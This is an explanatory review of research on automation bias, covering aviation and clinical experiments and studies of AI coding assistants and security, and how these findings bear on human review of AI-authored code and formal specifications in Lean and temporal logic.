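# Automation bias when people review AI-authored code and formal specifications

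## What is automation bias, and what does a reviewer of code or specifications have to check?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence that would confirm or refute it, even when contrary evidence is available. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among doctors using decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a widely used definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

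The same thing could happen in software. AI systems now write a lot of code and, increasingly, the mathematical statements that other programs check the code against. People still review much of this work before anyone relies on it. Researchers can test whether reviewers check it less carefully than they would a colleague's work and miss more errors as a result.

### Omission, commission and complacency

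Mosier and colleagues divided the errors into omission errors and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is accepting or acting on a machine's wrong output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* deals with software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. A doctor makes an omission error by overlooking a dangerous combination because no warning appeared, and a commission error by withholding a suitable medicine because of a mistaken warning.

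Code reviewers can make both commission and omission errors. Suppose an AI system writes a login function that admits anyone who leaves the password blank. A reviewer who approves the function because the system is usually right makes a commission error. Another reviewer might run a security scanner on it, see no warnings and stop reading, which is an omission error.

Complacency is a related idea from the study of people who supervise machines. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, sets three conditions for it: a person is monitoring an automated system, the monitoring falls below some normal rate, and a failure results. Complacency is therefore about how closely people monitor a system, while automation bias is about what they accept from it. Researchers had usually treated the two separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey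 reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single model. The distinction is still useful because people can consult the relevant information and still follow wrong advice, as some did in experiments cited in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

### Code review

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change before it joins the shared code base. The change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of edits with a short description of their purpose. The reviewer asks questions, then approves the request or sends it back. Automatic tests normally run on the same request, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down. The reviewer has to work out what the code does in other cases, such as a blank field or two users at once, and whether that behavior is intended. Code can be internally consistent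 and still do the wrong thing, and the purpose of a change often exists only in a conversation or in someone's head.

Formal mathematics has adopted the procedure. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements written in a language that a computer can check. People who know both the language and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Early contributors wrote everything by hand, but most of the recent submissions involve AI tools. Reviewers also increasingly use language models to compare a statement with its source.

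### Formal specifications and proof assistants

A formal specification is a statement in a logical or mathematical language of what a system must do, precise enough for a computer to check against. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, a first attempt might require that no number in the output be larger than the one after it:

out[i] ≤ out[i+1], for every position i that has a successor

Tests check a program on some inputs, whereas a proof can establish that it meets the specification on all of them. But this specification requires only that the output be in order, because its author forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it, since an empty list contains no pair in the wrong order. One could therefore give a valid proof that this useless program meets the specification.

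A misformalization is a formal statement that is well formed but does not mean what its author or user intended. Large verification projects have encountered this problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, needed many rounds of revision to make its specifications match the behaviour they wanted.

A proof assistant is a program for writing such statements and proofs and checking them. In Lean, a proof assistant common in AI work, a person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem statement and a proof, and a small core program (the kernel) checks that every step follows from the rules. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies standard definitions. A proof that passes the kernel is about as certain as mathematics gets, but only as a proof of the statement exactly as written. *Lean Atlas* (2026) likewise says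 that Lean's checker guarantees the logic of a proof but not that the statement has the intended content.

For systems that run continuously, such as a web server or a robot, engineers often need to specify the order of events, and temporal logic lets them do so. Linear temporal logic treats a run of the system as an endless sequence of states and adds a few operators to ordinary logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how people understand this language, use four:

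| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x always holds |
| F(x) | x holds at least once, now or later |
| X(x) | x holds in the next state |
| x U y | y eventually holds, and x holds until that point |

The requirement "every request eventually gets a reply" becomes G(request → F(reply)), which means that whenever there is a request, there is a reply at that moment or later. The formula F(request) → F(reply) is much weaker, though a hurried reader might accept it as equivalent. It requires only that if a request ever occurs, a reply occurs at some point, so a server that sends one reply on starting up and then ignores every request would pass. Even the correct formula sets no deadline, and a single late reply can satisfy it for a thousand earlier requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the engineers wanted. Greenman and colleagues point out that a user who misunderstands a property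 has no safeguard, because the tool applies it as written.

### What a proof leaves for people to check

Some misformalizations come from putting quantifiers in the wrong order. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the real line, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. The core of a faithful version is "there exists x in K such that, for all y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x)". Swapping the two quantifiers gives "for all y in K there exists x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true for any function because x can be chosen equal to y. Lean will accept a proof of either statement, and its output does not distinguish the theorem from the trivial version.

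Other errors depend on what the symbols mean in a particular system. *Formal Conjectures* includes a definition meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The original version required the coefficient at every natural number i to be odd. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient at every power, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been trivially provable because no counterexample could exist. The corrected version checks coefficients only up to the degree. A reviewer who read the original as ordinary mathematical English would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

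The project's maintainers had fixed 291 such misformalizations. They attributed 140 to misrepresenting the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, and 103 to misunderstanding how Lean handles types and operators. To help find them, the maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, an automatic prover, over the collection. Most of the proofs and disproofs it returns expose bad statements. Somebody still has to inspect each result and decide what the statement should have been, because the file doesn't record what it was meant to say.

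In November 2026, software and people divided the work of checking a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a proof of 17 million lines released by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds. Software established that the library compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that the proof is valid according to several independent checkers. The fourth ground, that Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, rests on careful vetting by experts in Lean and number theory, so people had to read the statement but not the whole proof.

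A reviewer also needs to know which text the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to put into Lean a written proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof factored the polynomial wrongly, but the chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but Lean checked only the chatbot's proof, not the faulty written one that a person would read.

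### Why guaranteed-safe AI depends on the comparison

One family of AI safety proposals depends almost entirely on correct specifications. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems carry a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

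Under this scheme, people do not need to understand the system or its proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that it is enough to understand the proof checker, which can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code. The checker cannot determine whether the specification captures what people mean by "harm", or whether the world model resembles the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between what people specify and what they intend is hard to close, and that a measure of harm that works well in normal situations may fail once a capable system optimises for it.

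One option on their scale of specifications is for AI systems to write the parts and for people to audit every one. They also expect AI to help with the audit, for example by generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ. The guarantee would still depend on people reading the AI-authored formal text closely, because auditors who approved it without doing so could end up with a valid proof of the wrong property.

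### Writing with AI, authorship labels and fluency

Three different questions about how AI affects human checking are easily confused. One is what happens when people write code with an AI. In that setting, the same person asks for the code, edits it and decides whether to keep it, so the outcome depends on the tool's quality and the user's skill as well as on trust. The finding that people with a coding assistant wrote less secure code and trusted it more comes from this setting, and it does not isolate the effect of review.

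Believing that an AI wrote something may separately affect how reviewers judge it. To test this, an experimenter can give two groups identical code with different authorship labels. An authorship label is what reviewers are told about who or what wrote the work, whether or not it is true. Any systematic difference between the groups' verdicts then comes from the label. An AI label could make verdicts more or less favorable, since some reviewers may trust AI-authored code less than a colleague's.

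Fluency is how polished and easy to read a piece of work is, regardless of whether it is correct. Tidy names and confident comments can make a function look finished, no matter who wrote it. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the clinical studies it found tested this directly.

The remedies differ too. If authorship labels made reviewers careless, a project could hide them, but that would not help if the cause were fluency. If people misjudged work because they had just produced it with an assistant, a second reviewer might help.

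### Measuring a reviewer

Working out what went wrong with a review requires counting false alarms as well as missed errors. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 specifications, 20 of them faulty, and flags 12 of the faulty ones and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The catch rate, the share of faulty items flagged, is 60%, and the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items flagged, is 10%.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, converts these two rates into two other quantities. It assumes that every item arouses some degree of doubt, that faulty items arouse more on average, and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a certain level. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells faulty items from correct ones, apart from any general readiness to accept. The acceptance threshold is how much doubt the reviewer needs before flagging an item. The usual measures of them are d′ and c:

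d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The reviewer's d′ is therefore 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5, and c is about 0.5. A higher c means the reviewer is more trusting.

Suppose the reviewer becomes more trusting and flags only 8 of the faulty specifications and 3 of the correct ones. The table also includes a reviewer who skims, catching 8 faults but still raising 8 false alarms.

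| Reviewer | Catches (of 20 faulty) | False alarms (of 80 correct) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| More trusting | 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Skimming | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The more trusting reviewer tells good specifications from faulty ones exactly as well as before, but misses four more faults. This loss isn't visible in overall accuracy, because false alarms fall by more than misses rise, so the number of correct verdicts goes up from 84 to 85. The loss is visible in the catch rate, but that is 40% for both the trusting reviewer and the skimming one. Only the false alarms distinguish the trusting reviewer, who is readier to accept specifications, from the skimming one, who has become worse at telling good from bad.

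## What did the classic experiments on automation bias find, and how far do they apply to review?

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias, in which 80 undergraduates used a simple flight simulator. Skitka's final report to NASA on the same research programme, *Automation*, describes the design in detail.

### The flight-simulator experiments

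Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the correct button. The eight short flights included 100 of these events. Half the students worked from the gauges and map alone. The other half also had an automated aid, which displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. The experimenters told this second group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

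The aid gave correct prompts for 88 of the events. It displayed nothing for six others, and on six occasions it recommended something the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

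The comparison between 41% and 3% is strong evidence because both groups faced the same events with the same instruments. The 65% figure has no such comparison, since students without an aid had no wrong recommendations to follow. Despite these errors, the aid improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, because they did much better on the 88 events it announced correctly.

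These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced events about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But those who thought it made them more accurate, or said that it let them off-load responsibility, made more omission and commission errors, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. They answered these questions after the flights, so the correlations cannot establish that off-loading responsibility caused the errors.

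Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In an experiment by other researchers, 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one.

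*Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots in highly automated cockpits, found that the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot's own account was therefore poor evidence of what the pilot had checked.

### Why people follow wrong advice

People who follow a wrong recommendation may not have looked at the other evidence, or they may have looked and given the machine more weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with a damaged engine. The computer indicated that engine 1 was failing, while the gauges indicated engine 2. The students made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges.

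The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their average was 0.01. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant also gave averages close to zero, although people often favoured whichever source recommended taking action. People used contrary evidence when it was in front of them, so Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mostly because people don't look for it.

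This is encouraging for designers, but the scenarios gave people both readings and the reliability of each, with no time pressure or competing work. Later results were less clear-cut. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed commission errors partly to neglected information and partly to a belief that the automated aid had better judgement. In other experiments, mentioned in the previous section, some people consulted the relevant information and still followed wrong advice.

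Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 article explains both patterns in terms of attention. Someone with several things to do tends to withdraw attention from whatever the machine is handling. If the machine is reliable, this usually does no harm, so the person learns to check less. Each uneventful day strengthens the habit, though noticing a failure can interrupt it. Attention can also lapse while someone is looking at the right instrument, so they see the reading without taking in what it means. On this account, complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention.

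An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) supports the account. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they detected almost all the failures. People seem to have stopped watching the engines because the system's reliability was constant and they had other tasks to do.

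### Evidence from medicine

Much of the later evidence comes from medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt selected 74 studies from several fields for their 2012 systematic review. They pooled a few of the clinical studies and estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether language models defer too much to security scanners, the review found that the bias is influenced by how the software presents its advice and how much effort people put into verifying it.

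Effort matters partly because some advice is much harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that clinicians defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check independently. It also cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI recommendations greatly improved accuracy but wrong ones reduced it significantly below its level without AI.

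The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, before and after seeing AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases the experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did seem to make them more severe, because hurried experts relied more on the wrong advice.

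Expertise only partly protects people from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
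|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got over half of those mammograms wrong. The drop from the middle column to the last overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have scored alone.

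More recent trials have used advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice, and chose the right leading diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

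The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad advice from ChatGPT than with good advice, even when trained to be critical of it, but it doesn't show how much they overtrusted it. A doctor who benefited from correct advice and ignored every wrong recommendation would also have scored lower in the group with planted errors, because that group received less useful help. A third group working without ChatGPT would have made it possible to separate the benefit lost by receiving less correct advice from the harm caused by following wrong advice.

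A follow-up suggests that people can become more discriminating if they learn which cases deserve suspicion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of them faulty. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Because they saw both the accuracy figure and the ratings, the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

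### Warnings, second people and accountability

Reminding people that machines make mistakes should help if they simply forget it. Skitka tested several reminders on 144 students in the flight simulator. She told some students that they could verify the aid's recommendations and others that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with each recommendation.

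Neither the display prompt nor the instruction that students must verify made a detectable difference. Explaining the bias reduced commission errors (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 in the ordinary group) but had no effect on omission errors. This fits the attentional account fairly well, because a recommendation on the screen can prompt a person to check it, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look for an event the aid has missed.

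In half of the sessions in the same experiment, a co-pilot also watched for events while working through multiplication problems. Adding the co-pilot did not reduce either kind of error. Skitka had expected this might happen, because people often put less effort into a shared task. In one earlier experiment on this "social loafing", people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as they did alone.

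Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this was an after-the-fact correlation, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Accountability seems to work better with students. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment, those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors.

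*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports another encouraging result. In the experiment, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated the difference. An experimenter's extra demand for accountability may have added little for professional pilots because they are already responsible for their decisions. The same could be true of programmers whose names appear on their approvals.

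### Why rare faults are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, whether or not a machine is involved, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues linked the effect more to a drop in people's readiness to report a target than to a drop in their ability to see one.

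In signal-detection terms, that is a change in the acceptance threshold with little change in sensitivity. Some movement of the threshold is reasonable. Suppose a share p of items is faulty, and missing a fault costs k times as much as raising a false alarm. Under the standard model, the threshold that minimises the total cost is:

c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d′

A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who treats the two mistakes as equally bad (k = 1) would then get these results:

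| Share of items that are faulty | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 in 5 | 43% | 5% |
| 1 in 50 | 3% | 0.04% |

The reviewer in the bottom row is almost always right, because almost everything is correct, but catches practically nothing. People do not usually move their thresholds that far. Still, the calculation means that a catch rate can fall because the reviewer is trying to be right as often as possible. If a missed fault is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for the 1-in-50 reviewer returns to zero and the catch rate to 77%, but the reviewer also questions 23% of the correct items. Those extra questions might be worthwhile for code that controls access to medical records.

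Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers may catch a smaller share of faults when an AI author makes fewer mistakes. Total harm can still fall, because fewer faults reach the reviewer. If mistakes fall from one in 5 items to one in 50 and the catch rate drops from 43% to 3%, the faults that get through decline from about 11 to 2 per hundred items, but the review then contributes very little to safety.

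Experiments with many planted faults do not reproduce conditions in which serious faults are rare. In the group of doctors given planted errors, half the recommendations were wrong, and 30% were wrong in the main set of mammograms. Reviewers who meet a serious fault once a month might do worse than people who meet one every few minutes.

### An AI author instead of an automated aid

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several of these classic works, including Parasuraman and Manzey's article, so they already inform discussion of AI in general. Applying them to review takes some care because the setting is different. In the flight simulator, Skitka and colleagues compared people who had perfect instruments and advice from an automated aid with people who had only the instruments. In code review, the AI wrote the code being checked, the reviewer may have no instrument that shows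 the right answer, and the natural comparison is with reviewing a colleague's code.

#### No second source

In the simulator, a student could check a recommendation by looking at another part of the screen. A code reviewer usually has to produce the equivalent evidence by tracing what the code does, running it or asking someone what it was supposed to do. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that neither the AI agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system when working on a large organisation's code. Evidence the reviewer needs is therefore missing unless the surrounding system records it.

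Formal specifications can be even harder to review. The only evidence that the sorting specification from the previous section is incomplete is an unwritten intention, which a reviewer may have to remember without help.

This makes missed errors harder to interpret. A student who followed a false alert and ignored a gauge with a normal reading had decisive evidence available. A reviewer who approves a subtle bug may have read every line carefully but lacked the skill or information to find it. Calling that automation bias would be too broad a use of the term, because the reviewer might have missed the same bug in a colleague's code. Skitka's scenarios suggest that people use contrary evidence when it is as visible as the machine's output, but this is less reassuring for review, where someone has to produce that evidence first.

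The comparison of 41% with 3% is even more specific because it concerns a monitor that fails to announce an event. It carries over most directly to reviewers who rely on a security scanner, a test suite or an AI reviewer. An AI that wrote the change is not acting as a monitor, though reviewers might treat its summary as one and read closely only the parts that the summary mentions. The simulator experiments did not test anything like that.

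#### The right comparison

Suppose reviewers catch half the faults in AI-authored code. If they also catch half the faults in equally difficult code by colleagues, AI authorship has not made their checking worse, even though it is far from perfect.

There are good reasons to expect people to over-trust colleagues too. The co-pilot experiment found no benefit from a second person, and Aviation Today lists social loafing among the possible causes of automation bias, with the computer acting as another team member. If that explanation is right, replacing a human author with an AI might change the reviewer's behaviour very little. The flight experiments and the two trials of doctors cannot show whether it would, because none included a group that received the same wrong advice from a person.

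Experiments on authorship labels can supply that comparison. If the work itself differs, the prevalence effect alone could look like bias. For example, if an AI's code contained fewer faults than a colleague's, reviewers might catch a smaller share of the AI's faults even if they trusted both authors equally.

#### What carries over

People probably also check less when a machine with a reliable record writes the work instead of advising them, because the effect depends on how people learn rather than on what the machine does. The effect could be stronger in review. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine soon finds out, but a programmer who approves a faulty change may learn of it months later or never, so they often don't see the failure in time for it to restore their attention. This is an inference from the attentional account, and it applies to a reliable colleague as well as to a reliable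 AI.

The prevalence effect should carry over to review for similar reasons, although reading code is slower and more deliberate than searching a picture. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than novices but still sometimes followed it, and an instruction to verify did little in the simulator. An organisation therefore has little basis for relying on senior staff and a reminder in its review guidelines. It also should not rely on reviewers' own reports of how carefully they checked, given what the pilots remembered.

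The effect sizes do not carry over to review. Students in the simulator had ten seconds to respond to a gauge and had to keep steering throughout. Reviewers can set their own pace, and checking is their whole task. Their situation is closer to the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues' participants noticed almost every failure, though a reviewer with 20 other pull requests waiting may be closer to the students. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national-security decisions, notes that the existing evidence tends to come from fairly small groups in the United States, which is another reason for caution.

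The classic experiments do not show whether people review AI-authored work less carefully than work by an equally reliable person. They also cannot show whether reviewers notice what an AI author has left out, such as a security check or a condition in a specification. Answering these questions requires experiments in which people review complete pieces of work and the researchers know where the faults are.

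## Do people who write code with an AI assistant produce less secure code and trust it more?

The best-known experiment on AI assistants and secure code tested people writing programs, not reviewing them. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people a series of small programming problems and let 33 of them use an assistant. Overall, the people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Automation bias could explain this result, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations.

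### Five security tasks

The other 14 people worked without the assistant. Perry and colleagues randomly assigned about twice as many people to use the assistant as to work without it, partly because they wanted plenty of data on how people phrase their requests. About two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. Everyone had up to two hours, could search the web and knew the problems concerned security. The assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and appeared in a separate panel from which participants could copy its output.

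Two of the authors listed the mistakes in all the answers and ranked them by severity. For each task they defined what counted as secure, partially secure or insecure, and two raters then classified every answer. The researchers discarded a sixth task because its wording was too vague. The table gives the share of each group whose answers were fully secure.

| Task | Language | With assistant | Without | A typical mistake |
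|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% | A cipher that is trivial to break |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% | A poor source of random numbers |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% | Paths that lead out of the folder |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% | User input that can run as a database command |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% | Mishandling of very large numbers |

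The evidence is strongest for encryption, where 52% of the assistant group gave an insecure answer, compared with 14% of the control group. The p-value was 0.017, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the assistant had no effect. The evidence for signing is weaker, because it compares one person in 33 with three in 14. Perry and colleagues give a p-value of 0.039, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.07.

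The database results are also inconsistent. According to the paper's text, 7% of the control group wrote code that an attacker could exploit through user input, but according to its table of outcomes, 21% did. The reported p-value of 0.041 matches the 7% figure. If 21% is correct, the difference from the assistant group's 36% would be far from statistically significant.

Perry and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that adjusted for programming experience, student status and security courses. In that model, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). The control group did better on four of the five tasks, so an effect is quite plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

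To measure confidence, the researchers asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely". The assistant group's average was higher on every task. On the encryption task, people with insecure answers averaged 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, although the 2.0 comes from only two people. One participant with the assistant, unsure about a detail of the encryption key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

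### An insecure answer that looked right

In the folder task, participants had to write a function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a folder called /safedir. Participant 1004, a graduate student who had programmed for 12 years but never taken a security course, first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file. The result worked. The participant then added an instruction not to open files outside /safedir, and the assistant produced a function that returns nothing unless the path starts with "/safedir". The participant accepted it as the final answer. In outline, such a function looks like this:

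```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The check matches the requirement almost word for word and passes the obvious tests. It allows /safedir/notes.txt and blocks /etc/passwd, a system file that lists user accounts. But two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so /safedir/../etc/passwd starts with the right characters and still leads to /etc/passwd. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, could also lead out of the folder. A secure version first works out where the path leads, then checks whether that place is inside /safedir.

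Accepting this function was a commission error but not necessarily a careless one, since the participant may never have come across the two-dot trick. Half of the control group gave insecure answers to the same task, compared with 73% of the assistant group. According to Perry and colleagues, people who got it right either already knew the technique or found it while searching the web, and assistant users may have searched less. If so, some of the harm came from what people didn't learn while writing the code, rather than from reading it too quickly.

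### Distrust and careful prompting

Assistant users who gave secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who gave insecure ones. On the folder task, their average trust ratings were 1.5 and 4.0, respectively. Perry and colleagues also found that 87% of secure answers involved significant edits to the assistant's output.

People also did better when they wrote the first line of the function they wanted or asked for small helper functions, and worse when they kept feeding the assistant's output back to it. Some participants adjusted the "temperature", a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who adjusted it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone.

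These are correlations, because nobody assigned people to distrust the assistant or to rework their prompts. People who already know what secure code looks like will probably distrust a bad suggestion, ask again and finish with better code, so prior knowledge could explain all three. There is some sign of this in the encryption task, where people without security experience copied 22% of the assistant's outputs and those with experience copied 9%. People also rated their trust after finishing the work, so noticing a flaw could have caused the distrust. An experiment that made randomly chosen users more suspicious would be a better test.

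### The smaller effect in "Lost at C"

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Lost at C* and found that the assistant reduced security little, if at all. They randomly divided 58 participants, nearly all students, into two equal groups and gave them two weeks to write 11 C functions for managing a shopping list. One group had an assistant, built on a smaller Codex model, that suggested code as they typed. Three of the researchers then read the programs together, without knowing which group each came from, and recorded the security bugs.

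Their statistical test was also different. Perry and colleagues looked for any difference between the groups, whereas Sandoval and colleagues asked whether they could rule out the possibility that the assistant made things more than 10% worse. In this "non-inferiority" test, the hypothesis to reject is

average with assistant > 1.1 × average without

where the averages are severe bugs per line of code. They could reject it for all the functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but fell just short for those that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The 10% margin is a convention from medical trials, and a security team might want a stricter one.

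The result here also depends on the measure. The assistant group had fewer severe bugs per line, but slightly more per compiled function (2.21 compared with 2.09). The group also wrote more code, and a longer program with the same number of bugs has fewer bugs per line without being any safer.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap in their results.

- Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks contained a trap, in which the easiest working answer was insecure. An assistant that reproduces common code can fall into these traps even if a person who looked up the problem would have avoided them. In the shopping-list program, almost every function gave students a chance to mishandle memory, and they did so without help.
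- Sandoval and colleagues studied only C. Perry and colleagues' own C task showed no clear difference either.
- Both samples consisted mostly of students, but one control group had 14 members and two hours, while the other had 29 members and two weeks.
- A single serious flaw made a whole answer insecure in Perry and colleagues' scoring. Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs, so one more bug in a program that already had several made little difference.

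The two studies also used different assistants, and comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered most. Their findings are closer than their headlines suggest, because the first study's pooled result was uncertain and the second study used a generous margin.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the bugs came from. Students in the assistant group typed 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the bugs, so the assistant's suggestions were about as buggy as the students' own work. The researchers followed one bug in particular, in which a program may keep using memory it has already released. Of the 24 assisted students whose programs had this bug, 17 first encountered it in a suggestion. One student received 69 suggestions containing the bug and accepted five. The student may not have noticed the bug in all of the other 64, because people can dismiss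 a suggestion by continuing to type.

### Studies with newer assistants

Developers stopped using the models in both experiments long ago. Later controlled studies have generally not found the same loss of security, but they also used different tasks, so better models may not fully explain the difference.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 44 professional developers using GitHub Copilot with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Each developer wrote one Java program with Copilot and another without it. One program set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail program to work, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

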